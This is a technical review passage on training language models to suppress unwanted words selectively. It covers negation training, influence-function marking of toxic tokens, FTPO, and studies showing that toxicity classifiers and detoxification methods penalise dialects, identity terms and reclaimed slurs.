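A contextual label is useful only if the model's predictions can respond to the context that justifies it. Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Understanding by Understanding Not* with BERT, a Google model that fills in a missing word using the text on both sides. The word "not" often had no effect on BERT's predictions. For example, BERT gave "Apple" the same probability in "iOS is developed by ..." and "iOS is not developed by ...".

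To correct this, the researchers took sentences from Wikipedia, negated them with grammatical rules, and applied the unlikelihood loss to one word in each. But most negated sentences are not obviously false. In one of their examples, a man did not advocate navigational improvements on the Sangamon River. The word "improvements" is wrong there only for a reader who knows that he did advocate them.

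The researchers therefore placed the original sentence before the negated one. They balanced these pairs with others in which the second sentence repeated the first. On the repeated sentences, a different loss, known as distillation, kept BERT's predictions close to those it made before training. The training pairs thus included both cases where the model should avoid the word and cases where it should leave the word's probability alone.

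The next table averages results over the test's four collections of facts. On a negated statement, BERT's top choice counts as an error if it is the word that would make the statement false.

| Training | Correct on plain statements | Errors on negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 9.0% |
| Distillation only | 17.2% | 8.0% |
| Unlikelihood without the original sentence | 17.3% | 8.1% |
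| Unlikelihood with the original sentence | 17.3% | 3.9% |

Without the original sentence, the unlikelihood loss added nothing to what distillation achieved alone. Hosseini and colleagues describe that version as poor on both tests, but their figures show no harm on plain statements. It failed because it suppressed the unwanted words too little. This is probably because nothing in the input showed why a word was penalised, and the penalised word was different in almost every example, so the model had no pattern to learn.

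With the original sentence, the effect was clearly selective. The log-probability of "Apple" stayed at −1.8 in the plain statement about iOS but fell from −1.8 to −3.1 in the negated one. With "Google" as the reference token, the log-ratio shifted by 0.1 in the plain statement and by 1.5 in the negated one. A context-free penalty would have shifted both log-ratios equally. This is a single example that the researchers chose to print, but it agrees with the averages.

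The method did not transfer easily to a larger version of BERT. At the same learning rate, errors on negated statements rose from 9.2% to 9.5%. A rate ten times higher reduced them to 7.7%, but correct answers on plain statements fell from 19.4% to 15.7%. The researchers say the larger model needs more tuning.

### Marking toxic positions in the training text

*IF-GUIDE* finds negative candidates in the training text itself, by estimating which tokens teach the model to write toxic text. It does this with influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one piece of training data counted slightly more. The score of a token at a given position is

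score = (g_toxic − g_safe) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss at that token)

A gradient is the direction in which a model's weights must move to change some quantity. g_toxic is the average direction that makes a set of known toxic texts more likely, and g_safe is the same for non-toxic texts. H describes how sharply the training loss curves, and dividing by it corrects for weights with unequal effects. A high score means learning this token at this position makes toxic text more likely.

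Subtracting g_safe removes tokens such as "the" and punctuation marks, which make text of every kind more likely. Scoring single tokens was also necessary. When the researchers scored whole documents by the standard method and deleted the highest-scoring half, toxicity fell by only 33% and perplexity rose by 21%.

To choose the candidates, the researchers took tokens in the top 1% of scores, starting with the documents that had the most of them, and added one neighbouring token on each side. They stopped when they reached 2% of the training text. The same word can have a high score in a threat and a low one in a manual, so these labels can depend on context. The neighbours are a weaker point, because where a high-scoring token stands alone, two of the three tokens that the method penalises are there only because of their position. But the method was much less effective without them. In tests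 on a model with 410 million parameters, 43% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation without neighbours, compared with 9% with one on each side. With two on each side, the share rose to 45%, probably because the wider window took in too much harmless text.

The training loss treats the marked and unmarked positions differently:

loss = −Σ log p(token), over unmarked positions + λ × Σ log p(token), over marked positions

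The penalty term directly lowers the log-probability of the marked token. The derivative of log p with respect to the token's own logit is 1 − p, so the penalty pushes that logit down with strength λ(1 − p). This push grows as p falls, whereas the unlikelihood push shrinks.

| Current probability of the token | Push from unlikelihood (α = 1) | Push from lowering log p (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
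| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

This term has no minimum, because log p can fall without limit. Only the loss on unmarked text counteracts it. Suppose that, after prefixes the model cannot tell apart, "kill" comes next 30 times in 100, and the method has marked 10 of those 30 uses. With λ = 1, each marked use cancels an unmarked one, which leaves 10 uses of "kill" against 70 of other words. The model's probability for "kill" then settles at 12.5%, down from 30%. If the method marks 15 or more of the 30, training pushes that probability towards zero, even for innocent uses. Benign uses are therefore safe only if the model can tell their prefixes from the toxic ones, or if they are clearly in the majority.

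A larger λ penalizes every marked use more heavily. In tests, setting λ to 0, so that the model did not learn from the marked tokens, worked better than removing toxic documents with a classifier. Raising λ to 1 reduced toxicity much further. When λ was above 1, training became unstable and the models tended to repeat tokens endlessly.

The table shows results for Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model that the researchers trained from scratch on a billion tokens of web text. Toxicity is the share of prompts for which an automatic classifier rated at least one of 25 continuations toxic. The last column gives accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the final word of a story passage.

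| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity on non-toxic text | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 18.74 | 50.9% |
| Removing documents with a listed word | 44.8% | 18.48 | 49.8% |
| Removing documents that a classifier calls toxic | 35.7% | 18.58 | 49.1% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 43.3% | 19.14 | 54.4% |
| Penalty at marked positions | 6.5% | 22.22 | 46.4% |

The penalty reduced toxicity far more than filtering did. Training evidently changed more than the model's use of a few words, because it also reduced stereotyping and other toxicity that can occur without swearwords. According to a second classifier, trained to detect such text, the share of prompts that led to it fell from 56.3% to 23.0% with the penalty, but only to 45.5% with the word filter.

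The method also made the models worse at predicting non-toxic text. Perplexity on that text rose by 19% for Pythia-1B and by 29% for a Llama model of the same size, compared with 4% for the smallest Pythia model. *IF-GUIDE* attributes the larger increases to the small amount of training text. Applying the method to models that had already finished ordinary training raised perplexity by at most 0.5%, and still cut the highest toxicity score among a prompt's 25 continuations by a factor of 3.0 to 4.9 on average.

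Neither measure tests the harmless uses most at risk of being suppressed. Both average over all kinds of words, and the researchers kept only test passages that the toxicity classifier scored below 0.25. If the classifier gives high scores to harmless text containing a word like "kill", the test leaves out the passages that would show whether the model suppresses that word too much.

Computing time also limits the method. Scoring a billion tokens with the Llama model takes 145 hours on one high-end graphics processor. A smaller model can do the scoring in 7.5 hours with similar results, but the researchers say the method is not yet practical for commercial models trained on trillions of tokens.

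### Unwanted outputs that training rarely sees

A push can also fade because the unwanted text no longer appears during training. Reinforcement learning, a standard way to train chat models, has the model write answers, scores them, and makes those with above-average scores more likely. It directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model writes that answer, so the push, averaged over many samples, is proportional to the answer's probability, as with unlikelihood.

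*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains a second model to produce low-scoring answers, then lowers the log-probability of those answers in the main model while ordinary reinforcement learning continues. In a small test, the main model completed "This man is a" with two tokens, which let the researchers calculate the exact probability of an output containing a listed word, usually a swearword. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered this probability quickly and then made little further progress. The new method lowered it much further, with nearly the same average score.

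The list was used only to measure the result. The scores came from a classifier that reads the text, so the training labels could depend on context. But as with contradictory replies, the penalty falls on every token of a bad answer, and the rest of training has to restore the probability of the harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues also found a better trade-off in larger tests, but the largest model had about a billion parameters, and the method needs roughly twice as much sampling for each update.

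### Final Token Preference Optimization

Paech and colleagues developed Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) to train a model on one position at a time. Each training example consists of a prefix that ends just before a listed phrase, the phrase's first token (which the model should reject), and a set of plausible alternatives. The backtracking sampler produces an example each time it goes back and finds other tokens that fit.

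The first part of the loss compares the logit of each alternative with that of the rejected token:

Δ = z(alternative) − z(rejected)

preference loss = log(1 + e^(m − Δ))

Here m is a margin, set to 2 by default. The push on the two logits is 1 / (1 + e^(Δ − m)). It is 0.99 when the rejected token leads by 3, and 0.88 when the two are level. When the alternative leads by exactly 2, this formula would still give a push of 0.5. A weight therefore switches it off:

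w = (m − Δ) / m, limited to the range from 0 to 1

The preference loss is a weighted average over the alternatives, with the most weight on those furthest behind the rejected token. An alternative that leads by the full margin has zero weight. When all of them do, the loss is zero and it stops pushing the rejected token down. Each alternative is then at least e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the rejected token, so with four alternatives the rejected token's probability is at most about 3%.

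The second part of the loss keeps the logits of the rejected token and its alternatives near their original values. It applies no penalty within a small window and penalizes the square of any movement beyond it. The third part penalizes the square of any change in the logits of all other tokens, however small.

The researchers measure these movements in logits because probabilities have to add up to 1. When "Elara" loses probability, all the other tokens gain some, even if their logits have not moved. A loss on probabilities would penalize those gains, which a loss on logits avoids.

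All three parts apply only at the marked position. The third part stops training from disturbing other words where the model was about to write "tapestry". It does not protect "tapestry" in an essay on weaving, because that is a different position.

### Four methods with the same lists

Paech and colleagues compared FTPO with their sampler, with a ban on the first token of each phrase, and with direct preference optimisation (DPO). For DPO, they used the same training examples but only one alternative for each. Like FTPO, DPO widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected token, but it has no margin at which it stops. With the β of 0.1 used here, its widening effect is still more than half its initial strength after the gap has grown by 10.

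The model was Gemma 3 12B. GPT-5 rated 1,000 stories per method for quality, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated much longer stories of about 30,000 tokens. Suppression is how much less often the listed patterns appeared.

| Method | Patterns on the list | Suppression | Story quality | Long-story quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.8 | 51.3 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 |
| FTPO | 4,000 | 90.2% | 67.3 | 49.4 |
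| FTPO | 8,000 | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 80.6% | 58.2 | 34.8 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 |

The sampler did best, removing every listed pattern without lowering quality. Token banning did by far the worst. Paech and colleagues call it unusable at 2,000 patterns, and at 8,000 its output scored 28 for quality and was full of constant repetition, misspelt words and incoherent sentences. This result is evidence against banning first tokens, but it doesn't apply to lists that match whole words.

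As the list grows, FTPO's advantage over DPO shrinks from ten points to two in suppression but widens in quality. Part of the quality gap is due to DPO's β setting. In a separate test with 1,000 patterns, raising β from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced DPO's quality loss to less than 1%, but its suppression rate was then 74.7%, compared with 94.4% for FTPO.

FTPO had little effect on general ability. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed within about one percentage point of the original 88.8%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 59.0% to 55.9% with the shortest list but did not fall with the longest. Since the drop did not grow with the length of the list, some of it may be chance variation between training runs. The quality scores all come from language models, and the researchers recommend repeating them with human raters.

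### What the safeguards contribute

The researchers also removed or strengthened individual safeguards. They trained each version until alternatives scored higher than the rejected token in 95% of examples or the data ran out. The table shows the average change in logits.

| Version | Quality | Suppression | Rejected token | Alternatives | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 67.9 | 84.5% | −3.93 | +1.23 | −0.26 |
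| Margin raised from 2 to 16 | 19.6 | 98.2% | −7.02 | +1.48 | −0.35 |
| No limit on the rejected token and alternatives | 39.7 | 94.5% | −8.31 | −2.91 | −3.17 |
| Strong limit on them | 69.7 | 55.9% | −1.50 | +1.18 | +0.07 |

By default, training lowers the rejected token by about 3.7 relative to the unrelated tokens and by about 5.2 relative to the alternatives. The first drop is close to the penalty of 4 in the earlier examples, but training applies it only at selected positions.

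Raising the margin to 16 effectively disables the switch. The model then got the best suppression score in the table but collapsed into repeating single words. A model that repeats one word rarely writes a listed phrase, so a suppression score is of little use without a measure of quality. Removing the limit on the rejected token and its alternatives also damaged the writing, and lowered even the unrelated tokens by 3.17 on average. Making that limit strong preserved quality but prevented much of the learning.

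The training worked better on some models than on others. With a list of 1,000 patterns, Mistral Small reached 89.5% suppression and its quality score rose from 72.9 to 74.6. Llama 3.3 70B was prone to repetition and other faults after training, so the researchers changed only its output layer, which turns the model's internal representation of the text into logits. Its quality score fell by about one point, and suppression reached only 66.4%. The weaker result may be partly because an output layer can separate two contexts only as far as the earlier layers have already separated them.

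### Using the method against repetitive loops

FTPO does not need a word list. Liquid AI, a company that develops small language models, used it in 2026 to stop models from repeating the same passage until they run out of space. In Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, a detector looks for a section repeated at least four times over at least 60 characters. The method rejects the first token of the first repeat and trains the model to prefer up to 20 plausible alternatives at that position.

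Liquid AI reports that loops fell from 10.2% to 1.4% of answers to hard mathematics and programming questions for an early version of its LFM2.5-2.6B model. For Qwen3.5-4B, an open model from Alibaba, they fell from 22.9% to 1% under greedy decoding. Scores on other tests rose, which Liquid AI attributes entirely to the reduction in loops. *Antislop*'s lead author, Sam Paech, wrote the company's article, so it is not an independent check of the method.

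The choice of position matters because the tokens that started the loops also have ordinary uses. The most common was "the", with 11.4% of cases, and others included "So", "Alternatively" and "Wait". A developer could not ban "the" everywhere. "Wait" often introduces a useful check in a model's reasoning and is a problem only when it leads back into the same passage. Because the detector labels loops rather than particular words, "Wait" can be a rejected token in one answer and go unpenalized in another.

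Even so, the company had to limit how often the most frequent tokens appeared as rejected examples, because suppressing them too much made the model reason worse. It also stopped training once alternatives beat the rejected token in 35% of examples, compared with 85% in the main *Antislop* experiments. Longer training tended to damage the model and often created new loops.

### Context-free labels in a context-aware loss

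When training positions are chosen by matching a list, as in the *Antislop* experiments, FTPO uses the prefix to find alternatives and calculate the training update, but not to decide whether the listed word was wrong there. It labels the word as unwanted wherever the model writes it and a plausible alternative exists.

Suppose "kill" is on the list. In the instruction about the hung program, the sampler produces an example that rejects "kill" in favour of "end". In the threat, it produces one that rejects "kill" in favour of "hurt". Training to the full margin requires the alternative to lead by 2 in both cases:

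| Context | Lead of "kill" before training | Lead required after training | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer instruction | 2.08 over "end" | −2 | 4.08 |
| Threat | 0.76 over "hurt" | −2 | 2.76 |

The penalty depends on context, but in the wrong direction. It is larger in the instruction, where the use is benign, because "kill" had a bigger lead to overcome there. Early stopping and the limits on logits would reduce both shifts in practice, but neither favours the benign use.

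A benign use, such as a quotation, produces a training example only if an alternative passes the sampler's filter. The *Antislop* software also lets a developer exempt words from the list, but an exemption, like a ban, applies to every use of a word.

Other methods in this section protect benign uses more than FTPO with a word list, which has no training example in which a listed word is correct. Welleck and colleagues never penalise the token that the training text actually uses next. Under *IF-GUIDE*'s loss, every unmarked use of a word raises its probability. Hosseini and colleagues include examples in which the right outcome is no change.

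A developer could add such examples without changing the loss for unwanted uses. A classifier or a person could read each prefix and pick out those where the listed word was appropriate. Training would no longer penalize the word after those prefixes, and would instead hold its logit at the original value. The labels would then depend on context, but they would include the judge's mistakes and cover only the kinds of text in the training prompts. The prompts for *Antislop* came from a creative-writing collection, and would seldom lead a model to explain how to stop a computer program.

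## Can a method that reads the context still react to single words?

A method must read the prefix to penalise a word selectively, but it can read the whole prefix and still penalise the word almost everywhere, because its classifier may have learned to score the word instead of the sentence. This happens when the word occurs mostly in hostile text in the training data.

### How a word comes to stand for the sentence

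*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined a toxicity classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". In the training data, "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall.

These frequencies show how much the classifier could learn from the word alone. If 9.6% of all comments were toxic, as in the researchers' test set, and 3% of those contained "gay", then toxic comments with the word made up about 0.29% of all comments. Since 0.5% of all comments contained the word, about 58% of the comments with it were toxic. Seeing "gay" therefore multiplied the odds that a comment was toxic by about 13.

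The classifier was a neural network that could have used the surrounding words to tell toxic uses of a word from harmless ones. But as Dixon and colleagues explain, a model learns to do this only if the data contain enough examples that require it. By the same calculation, only about 270 of the comments used "gay" without being toxic.

A penalty built on such a classifier can end up the same in every context. As an extreme case, suppose the classifier simply adds the evidence from the next word to the evidence from the prefix:

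log-odds of an acceptable text = a(prefix) − w(v)

A method that weights tokens by these odds, as DExperts does, adds α times this quantity to each logit. The term a(prefix) is the same for every candidate, so the softmax cancels it. This leaves a context-free penalty of α × w(v). For "gay", w would be log 13, or about 2.6. With α = 2, the penalty would be about 5.1 in both a wedding announcement and a hateful post.

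The ideal rule uses the probability of an acceptable text instead of the odds, so its penalty would still vary with the prefix, but for the wrong reason. If the text would otherwise have a 98% chance of being acceptable, "gay" lowers the chance to 79%, a penalty of 0.2. If the chance would otherwise be 50%, the word lowers it to 7%, a penalty of 1.9. The penalty grows when the classifier rates the rest of the text as less likely to be acceptable, even if this use of the word is innocent.

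### Dialect as a signal of toxicity

The same problem affects dialects. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, scored "I saw him yesterday" as 6% toxic and "I saw his ass yesterday" as 95% toxic, although speakers of African American English understand both as harmless.

The researchers examined two collections of tweets that developers often used to train hate-speech classifiers. The creators of one collection had found its 24,783 tweets by searching for words from a list of 1,000 hate-speech terms, so the list influenced the data before any classifier was trained on it. Annotators labelled 77% of these tweets offensive and 17% harmless.

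Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each collection. The first wrongly classified 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. The second wrongly classified 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive. It also classified as normal 30.5% of the White-aligned tweets labelled abusive, hateful or spam, compared with 4.2% of those in African American English.

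The researchers inferred dialect with the same kind of statistical model whose labels Deas and colleagues later found unreliable on web pages, but they also tested tweets from people who had reported their own race. The first classifier labelled 20.0% of the tweets by African American users and 13.5% of those by White users as offensive. This gap was smaller than the one with inferred dialect (38.7% against 18.5%). Both comparisons assume that the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average.

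Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on five sets of tweets (*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, 2019), so the result does not depend on one dataset.

### HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tested whether classifiers could distinguish hateful sentences from harmless ones that use the same words. Its 3,728 short test cases cover 29 types of expression, including reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves without hostility, and counter-speech, which quotes or describes hate to condemn it. Five annotators checked every case.

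The next table shows the share of cases each classifier flagged as hateful. The two BERT models were trained on the tweet collections Sap and colleagues examined. SiftNinja was a commercial moderation tool.

| Type of text | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful cases | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| Hateful uses of slurs | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
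| Reclaimed slurs | 60.5% | 66.7% | 71.6% | 81.5% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 73.4% | 67.1% | 84.4% | 20.2% |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | 87.2% | 88.0% | 96.2% | 3.8% |
| Neutral mentions of a group | 79.4% | 41.3% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Harmless swearing | 1.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |

All four classifiers flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as hateful ones. The two tests use different mixes of slurs, so the rates are not exactly comparable, but they provide no evidence that the classifiers could distinguish the two uses. A penalty based on such a classifier would suppress the benign uses at least as often as the harmful ones.

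Errors also depended on the particular word. The first BERT model accepted 17 of 19 reclaimed uses of a slur for Black people but none of the 15 reclaimed uses of "queer". The second accepted 11 of the uses of "queer" but none of the uses of the other slur. The models had the same design, so the difference probably comes from their training data.

Swearing is an exception. The BERT models and Perspective flagged almost no harmless swearing and caught between 73% and 100% of hate that contained swearwords. They could use context to tell the two apart, presumably because the training data contained many examples of each. SiftNinja's good results on most harmless text mean little, because it flagged only 9% of the hateful cases.

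### From biased judges to lost text

Two studies in 2021 measured what happens when developers use such classifiers to make a language model less toxic. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four methods to GPT-2 Medium, all based on one set of online comments with toxicity labels:

- further training on non-toxic comments only (DAPT)
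- adjusting the model's internal activations with a toxicity classifier (PPLM)
- reweighting the next token with a second, smaller language model (GeDi)
- generating ten outputs and keeping the one that a classifier rates least toxic

They then measured perplexity on three sets of non-toxic tweets. One was in White-aligned English, one contained equivalents of those tweets in African American English, and one mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The fourth method acts on finished texts, so it does not change the model's perplexity.

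The other three raised perplexity on all the non-toxic tweets, but more on those in African American English and those that mentioned minorities. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on the identity mentions, which correspond to average losses of 0.74 and 1.46 in log-probability per token. Perplexity usually changes little when only a few rare words become less likely, so an increase this large suggests that the damage extended to the rest of the sentence.

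Unmodified GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. As Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's strength, the ratio approached 400, at which point the model could barely predict African American English.

The researchers also asked crowdworkers to compare each method's continuations of 100 tweet openings, half in each dialect, with those of unmodified GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, and all except DAPT made the text less fluent. Quality was lower on every measure when the opening was in African American English, and the methods tended to change the subject. Raters preferred GeDi for staying on topic only half as often with these openings as with White-aligned ones.

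Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to biased labels. Annotators who do not know the dialect can mistake it for hostility, and many toxic comments attack minorities by name. This explanation fits the earlier findings, but the researchers did not repeat the experiment with corrected labels. Differences between online comments and tweets could also explain part of the gap, if tweets in the dialect resemble the comments less than White-aligned tweets do.

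Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested PPLM and two kinds of filter with a larger model, which had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on C4. The training filter removed documents that Perspective scored above a threshold, and at its strictest it kept 22% of C4. The output filter generated up to four continuations, stopped if a separate BERT classifier rated one as very unlikely to be toxic, and otherwise returned the one rated least likely to be toxic.

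The methods worked very well by Perspective's scores. The unmodified model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 44% of non-toxic prompts. PPLM lowered that share to 25%, the strictest training filter to 17%, the output filter to 5%, and the two filters together to 1%.

The researchers measured how much the training filter hurt performance on different groups' text by comparing each filtered model's loss with the unmodified model's loss on the same text. The baseline matters because the unmodified model already did worse on some kinds of text, with a loss of 5.53 per token on tweets in African American English and 4.77 on White-aligned tweets. Filtering raised the loss on both, but more on the tweets in African American English.

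For Wikipedia sentences about people, the pattern was similar:

| Text | Loss before filtering | Effect of the training filter |
|---|---|---|
| Female actors | 3.414 | Larger increase |
| Male actors | 3.412 | Smaller increase |
| Hispanic Americans | 3.46, the lowest of the ethnic groups | Largest increase of the ethnic groups |
| European Americans | 3.68 | Smaller increase than for marginalised groups |

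The filter created a gap between women and men, and did the most damage to the ethnic group whose text the model had predicted best. The sentences came from an encyclopedia, so hostile language is unlikely to explain these results.

Perspective's high toxicity scores also became less reliable as filtering became stricter. Human raters judged most high-scoring continuations to be false positives. Of the continuations from the most strictly filtered model that Perspective scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". A developer who tried to lower the scores further could therefore remove the word rather than any hostility.

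Perspective and the human raters also disagreed about dialect. After strict filtering, 22% of prompts in African American English and 14% of White-aligned prompts led to at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic. Human raters gave the continuations an average toxicity score of 0.02 for the African American English prompts and 0.04 for the White-aligned ones. With 100 samples per group, this difference is within the margin of error, so the human ratings show no evidence of the gap in Perspective's scores.

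### When a small loss hides a large one

The output filter raised loss by only 0.09 to 0.13 per token for every group in the Wikipedia sentences, which makes it look fair. Welbl and colleagues show that this result is weak evidence. If a filter accepts every possible text with a probability of at least ε, then the loss on a text of n tokens can rise by at most

−(1/n) × log ε

Suppose a filter rejects 99% of texts about female actors and accepts everything else. For a text of 50 tokens, the loss rises by at most log(100)/50, or 0.09 per token, even though the text is up to 100 times less likely to reach the reader. A large gap in loss is therefore good evidence of bias, but a small gap does not rule it out. For an output filter, an evaluator learns more by counting how many harmless texts about each group the filter rejects.

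### Language models as judges

Language models have since replaced many of these classifiers as judges. They were trained on far more innocent uses of most words, so they should depend less on any single word. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested this by running HateCheck on four recent models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Each model's score, the average of its accuracy on hateful cases and its accuracy on harmless ones, was between 95.3% and 96.6%. Perspective, the best classifier in the original study, scored 69% on the same measure.

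The test is public, so the newer models may have seen its sentences in training, but an improvement this large still suggests that the problem has shrunk. To isolate the effect of the identity word, Wang and Song used 421 sentence templates and changed only which of seven groups each sentence named. This largely removed the differences between groups in how often the models flagged harmless sentences. The differences that remained in the full test came from reclaimed slurs, which it includes for only some of the groups.

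Single words still affected the verdict on hateful sentences, but they could make a judge too lenient. Changing only the group named in the sentence reversed the verdict for 10.5% of the hateful templates with Hy4, 6.2% with DeepSeek, 2.2% with GLM and 0.9% with MiniMax. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than it missed the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 did not flag "I really can't stand women like you", but flagged the sentence when it named any other group.

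The models' explanations differed too. For 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed hate against women, it described the statement as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, but cited protected status for at least one other group. These explanations may not reflect how the model reached its verdict. But adding a definition that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap, so a clearer instruction alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

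Reclaimed slurs remain difficult for methods that read the context. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general-purpose models and four moderation systems on 300 posts labelled by members of the affected communities. None of the systems reliably agreed with the communities' labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. Giving the models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed their explanations more than their decisions. But the systems included GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, which are well behind current models, so the study does not show how the newest ones would do.

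Other recent studies found the same weakness in tools that developers still use or sell. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that they often relied on identity terms such as "black". The services flagged too much counter-speech and too many reclaimed slurs, yet missed hate in coded language. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, an open classifier, gave text in African American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high, on average, as text in standard English.

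Keyword errors also occur outside hate speech. *COGNIT-Guard*, a 2026 paper on filters that check requests before a model sees them, reports that its untrained comparison model wrongly flagged 85 of 238 legitimate legal questions containing high-risk words (36%). One such question asked whether posting radical slogans was a crime under a particular article of the law. An error analysis in *GLiGuard* (2026) traces false alarms to harmless uses of "charge", "punish" and "burn it down", although some apparent errors were prompts that the benchmark had arguably mislabelled as safe.

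A judge's bias matters most when its scores are used to train another model. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) examined reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. The reward models' accuracy in predicting human preferences was 4% lower on average for African American Language than for White Mainstream English, and they often scored the latter higher. A model trained on these scores could learn to avoid African American Language even if none of its words were on a banned list.

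Language models can also lose dialect for reasons other than a toxicity penalty. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six language models preferred standard-English continuations even when the preceding text was in African American English.

### Remedies

Dixon and colleagues balanced their training data by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, so that the most affected identity words were no more common in toxic text than in other text of similar length. They then measured how far the false-positive rate for each identity word differed from the overall rate on artificial test sentences, and added up the differences. The total fell by 29%. Adding the same number of random passages raised it by 5%, so the improvement did not come from extra data alone. The classifier still ranked ordinary comments by toxicity almost exactly as well as before.

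This remedy takes little labeling work, because the researchers could assume that encyclopedia text was non-toxic, and 99.5% of passages were in a check of 1,000. But most of the difference between words remained. The developer also has to know which words to balance, because any word left out gets no protection.

A developer can also train on counterfactual pairs, which are harmful and harmless examples that share the same suspicious words. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier trained this way. Its training data pairs harmful requests about arson with questions about fire investigation that also contain words such as "accelerant" and "ignition point". Because these words appear in both kinds of example, the classifier can't use them to tell the two apart. It may still learn another shortcut, such as the more formal style of a professional's question. The closest measured result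 is the selective effect that Hosseini and colleagues achieved with paired sentences on negation.

**Better labels.** Balanced data and counterfactual pairs cannot correct a label from an annotator who mistook dialect for an insult. Sap and colleagues therefore asked annotators to rate 1,351 tweets, telling some the tweet's likely dialect and asking others to consider the author's likely race. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 with either kind of information. The researchers did not train a classifier on the new ratings, so the effect on a penalty is unknown. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of this literature, cites a later study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

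A judge that sees the whole conversation can tell whether a hateful phrase is a quotation or whether two people are joking. HateCheck cannot measure this benefit because each of its cases is a separate short text. The evidence for adding information about the author is mixed. It changed the annotators' ratings. But when Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, gave a classifier a prediction of whether the text's author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community, the classifier recognised reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish only about as well as a strong BERT model without the prediction. The prediction came from the text itself, so it may have added little that the BERT model could not already use.

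For some words, even a method that read the prefix perfectly would not have enough information to judge whether a use is hostile. The same sentence can be friendly from a member of a group and hostile from an outsider, and the text may not show who is speaking. A language model belongs to no group, and Welbl and colleagues consider it unsafe for a model to use reclaimed slurs at all, though they accept that some applications need an exception. On that view, suppressing a reclaimed slur in the model's own voice is not over-suppression, but suppressing it in a quotation or in dialogue that a user requests still can be.

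## Does a penalty trained in one context stay in that context?

A penalty trained in one context may affect others because the model uses the same weights for every prefix. A training step that makes "kill" less likely in a threat also changes the calculation after every other prefix. The effect is strongest after prefixes that the model represents similarly to the threat. A developer can therefore penalise only harmful uses of a word and still suppress harmless ones.

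### How an update spreads

The simplest case is the model's output layer. It computes a token's logit by multiplying two lists of numbers, item by item, and adding up the results:

z(v | prefix) = w(v) · h(prefix)

Here h(prefix) is the model's internal representation of the text so far, and w(v) holds the weights for token v. Suppose training changes only the weights for "kill", and only on the threat. The update moves those weights directly away from h(threat), so the logit of "kill" also changes in the instruction about the hung program:

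change in the instruction = change in the threat × [h(threat) · h(instruction)] / [h(threat) · h(threat)]

If the two representations have the same length, the fraction is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. If the similarity were, say, 0.6, a penalty of 4 in the threat would produce a penalty of 2.4 in the instruction. The probability of "kill" in the instruction would fall from 0.80 to 0.27, even though no training example mentioned computers.

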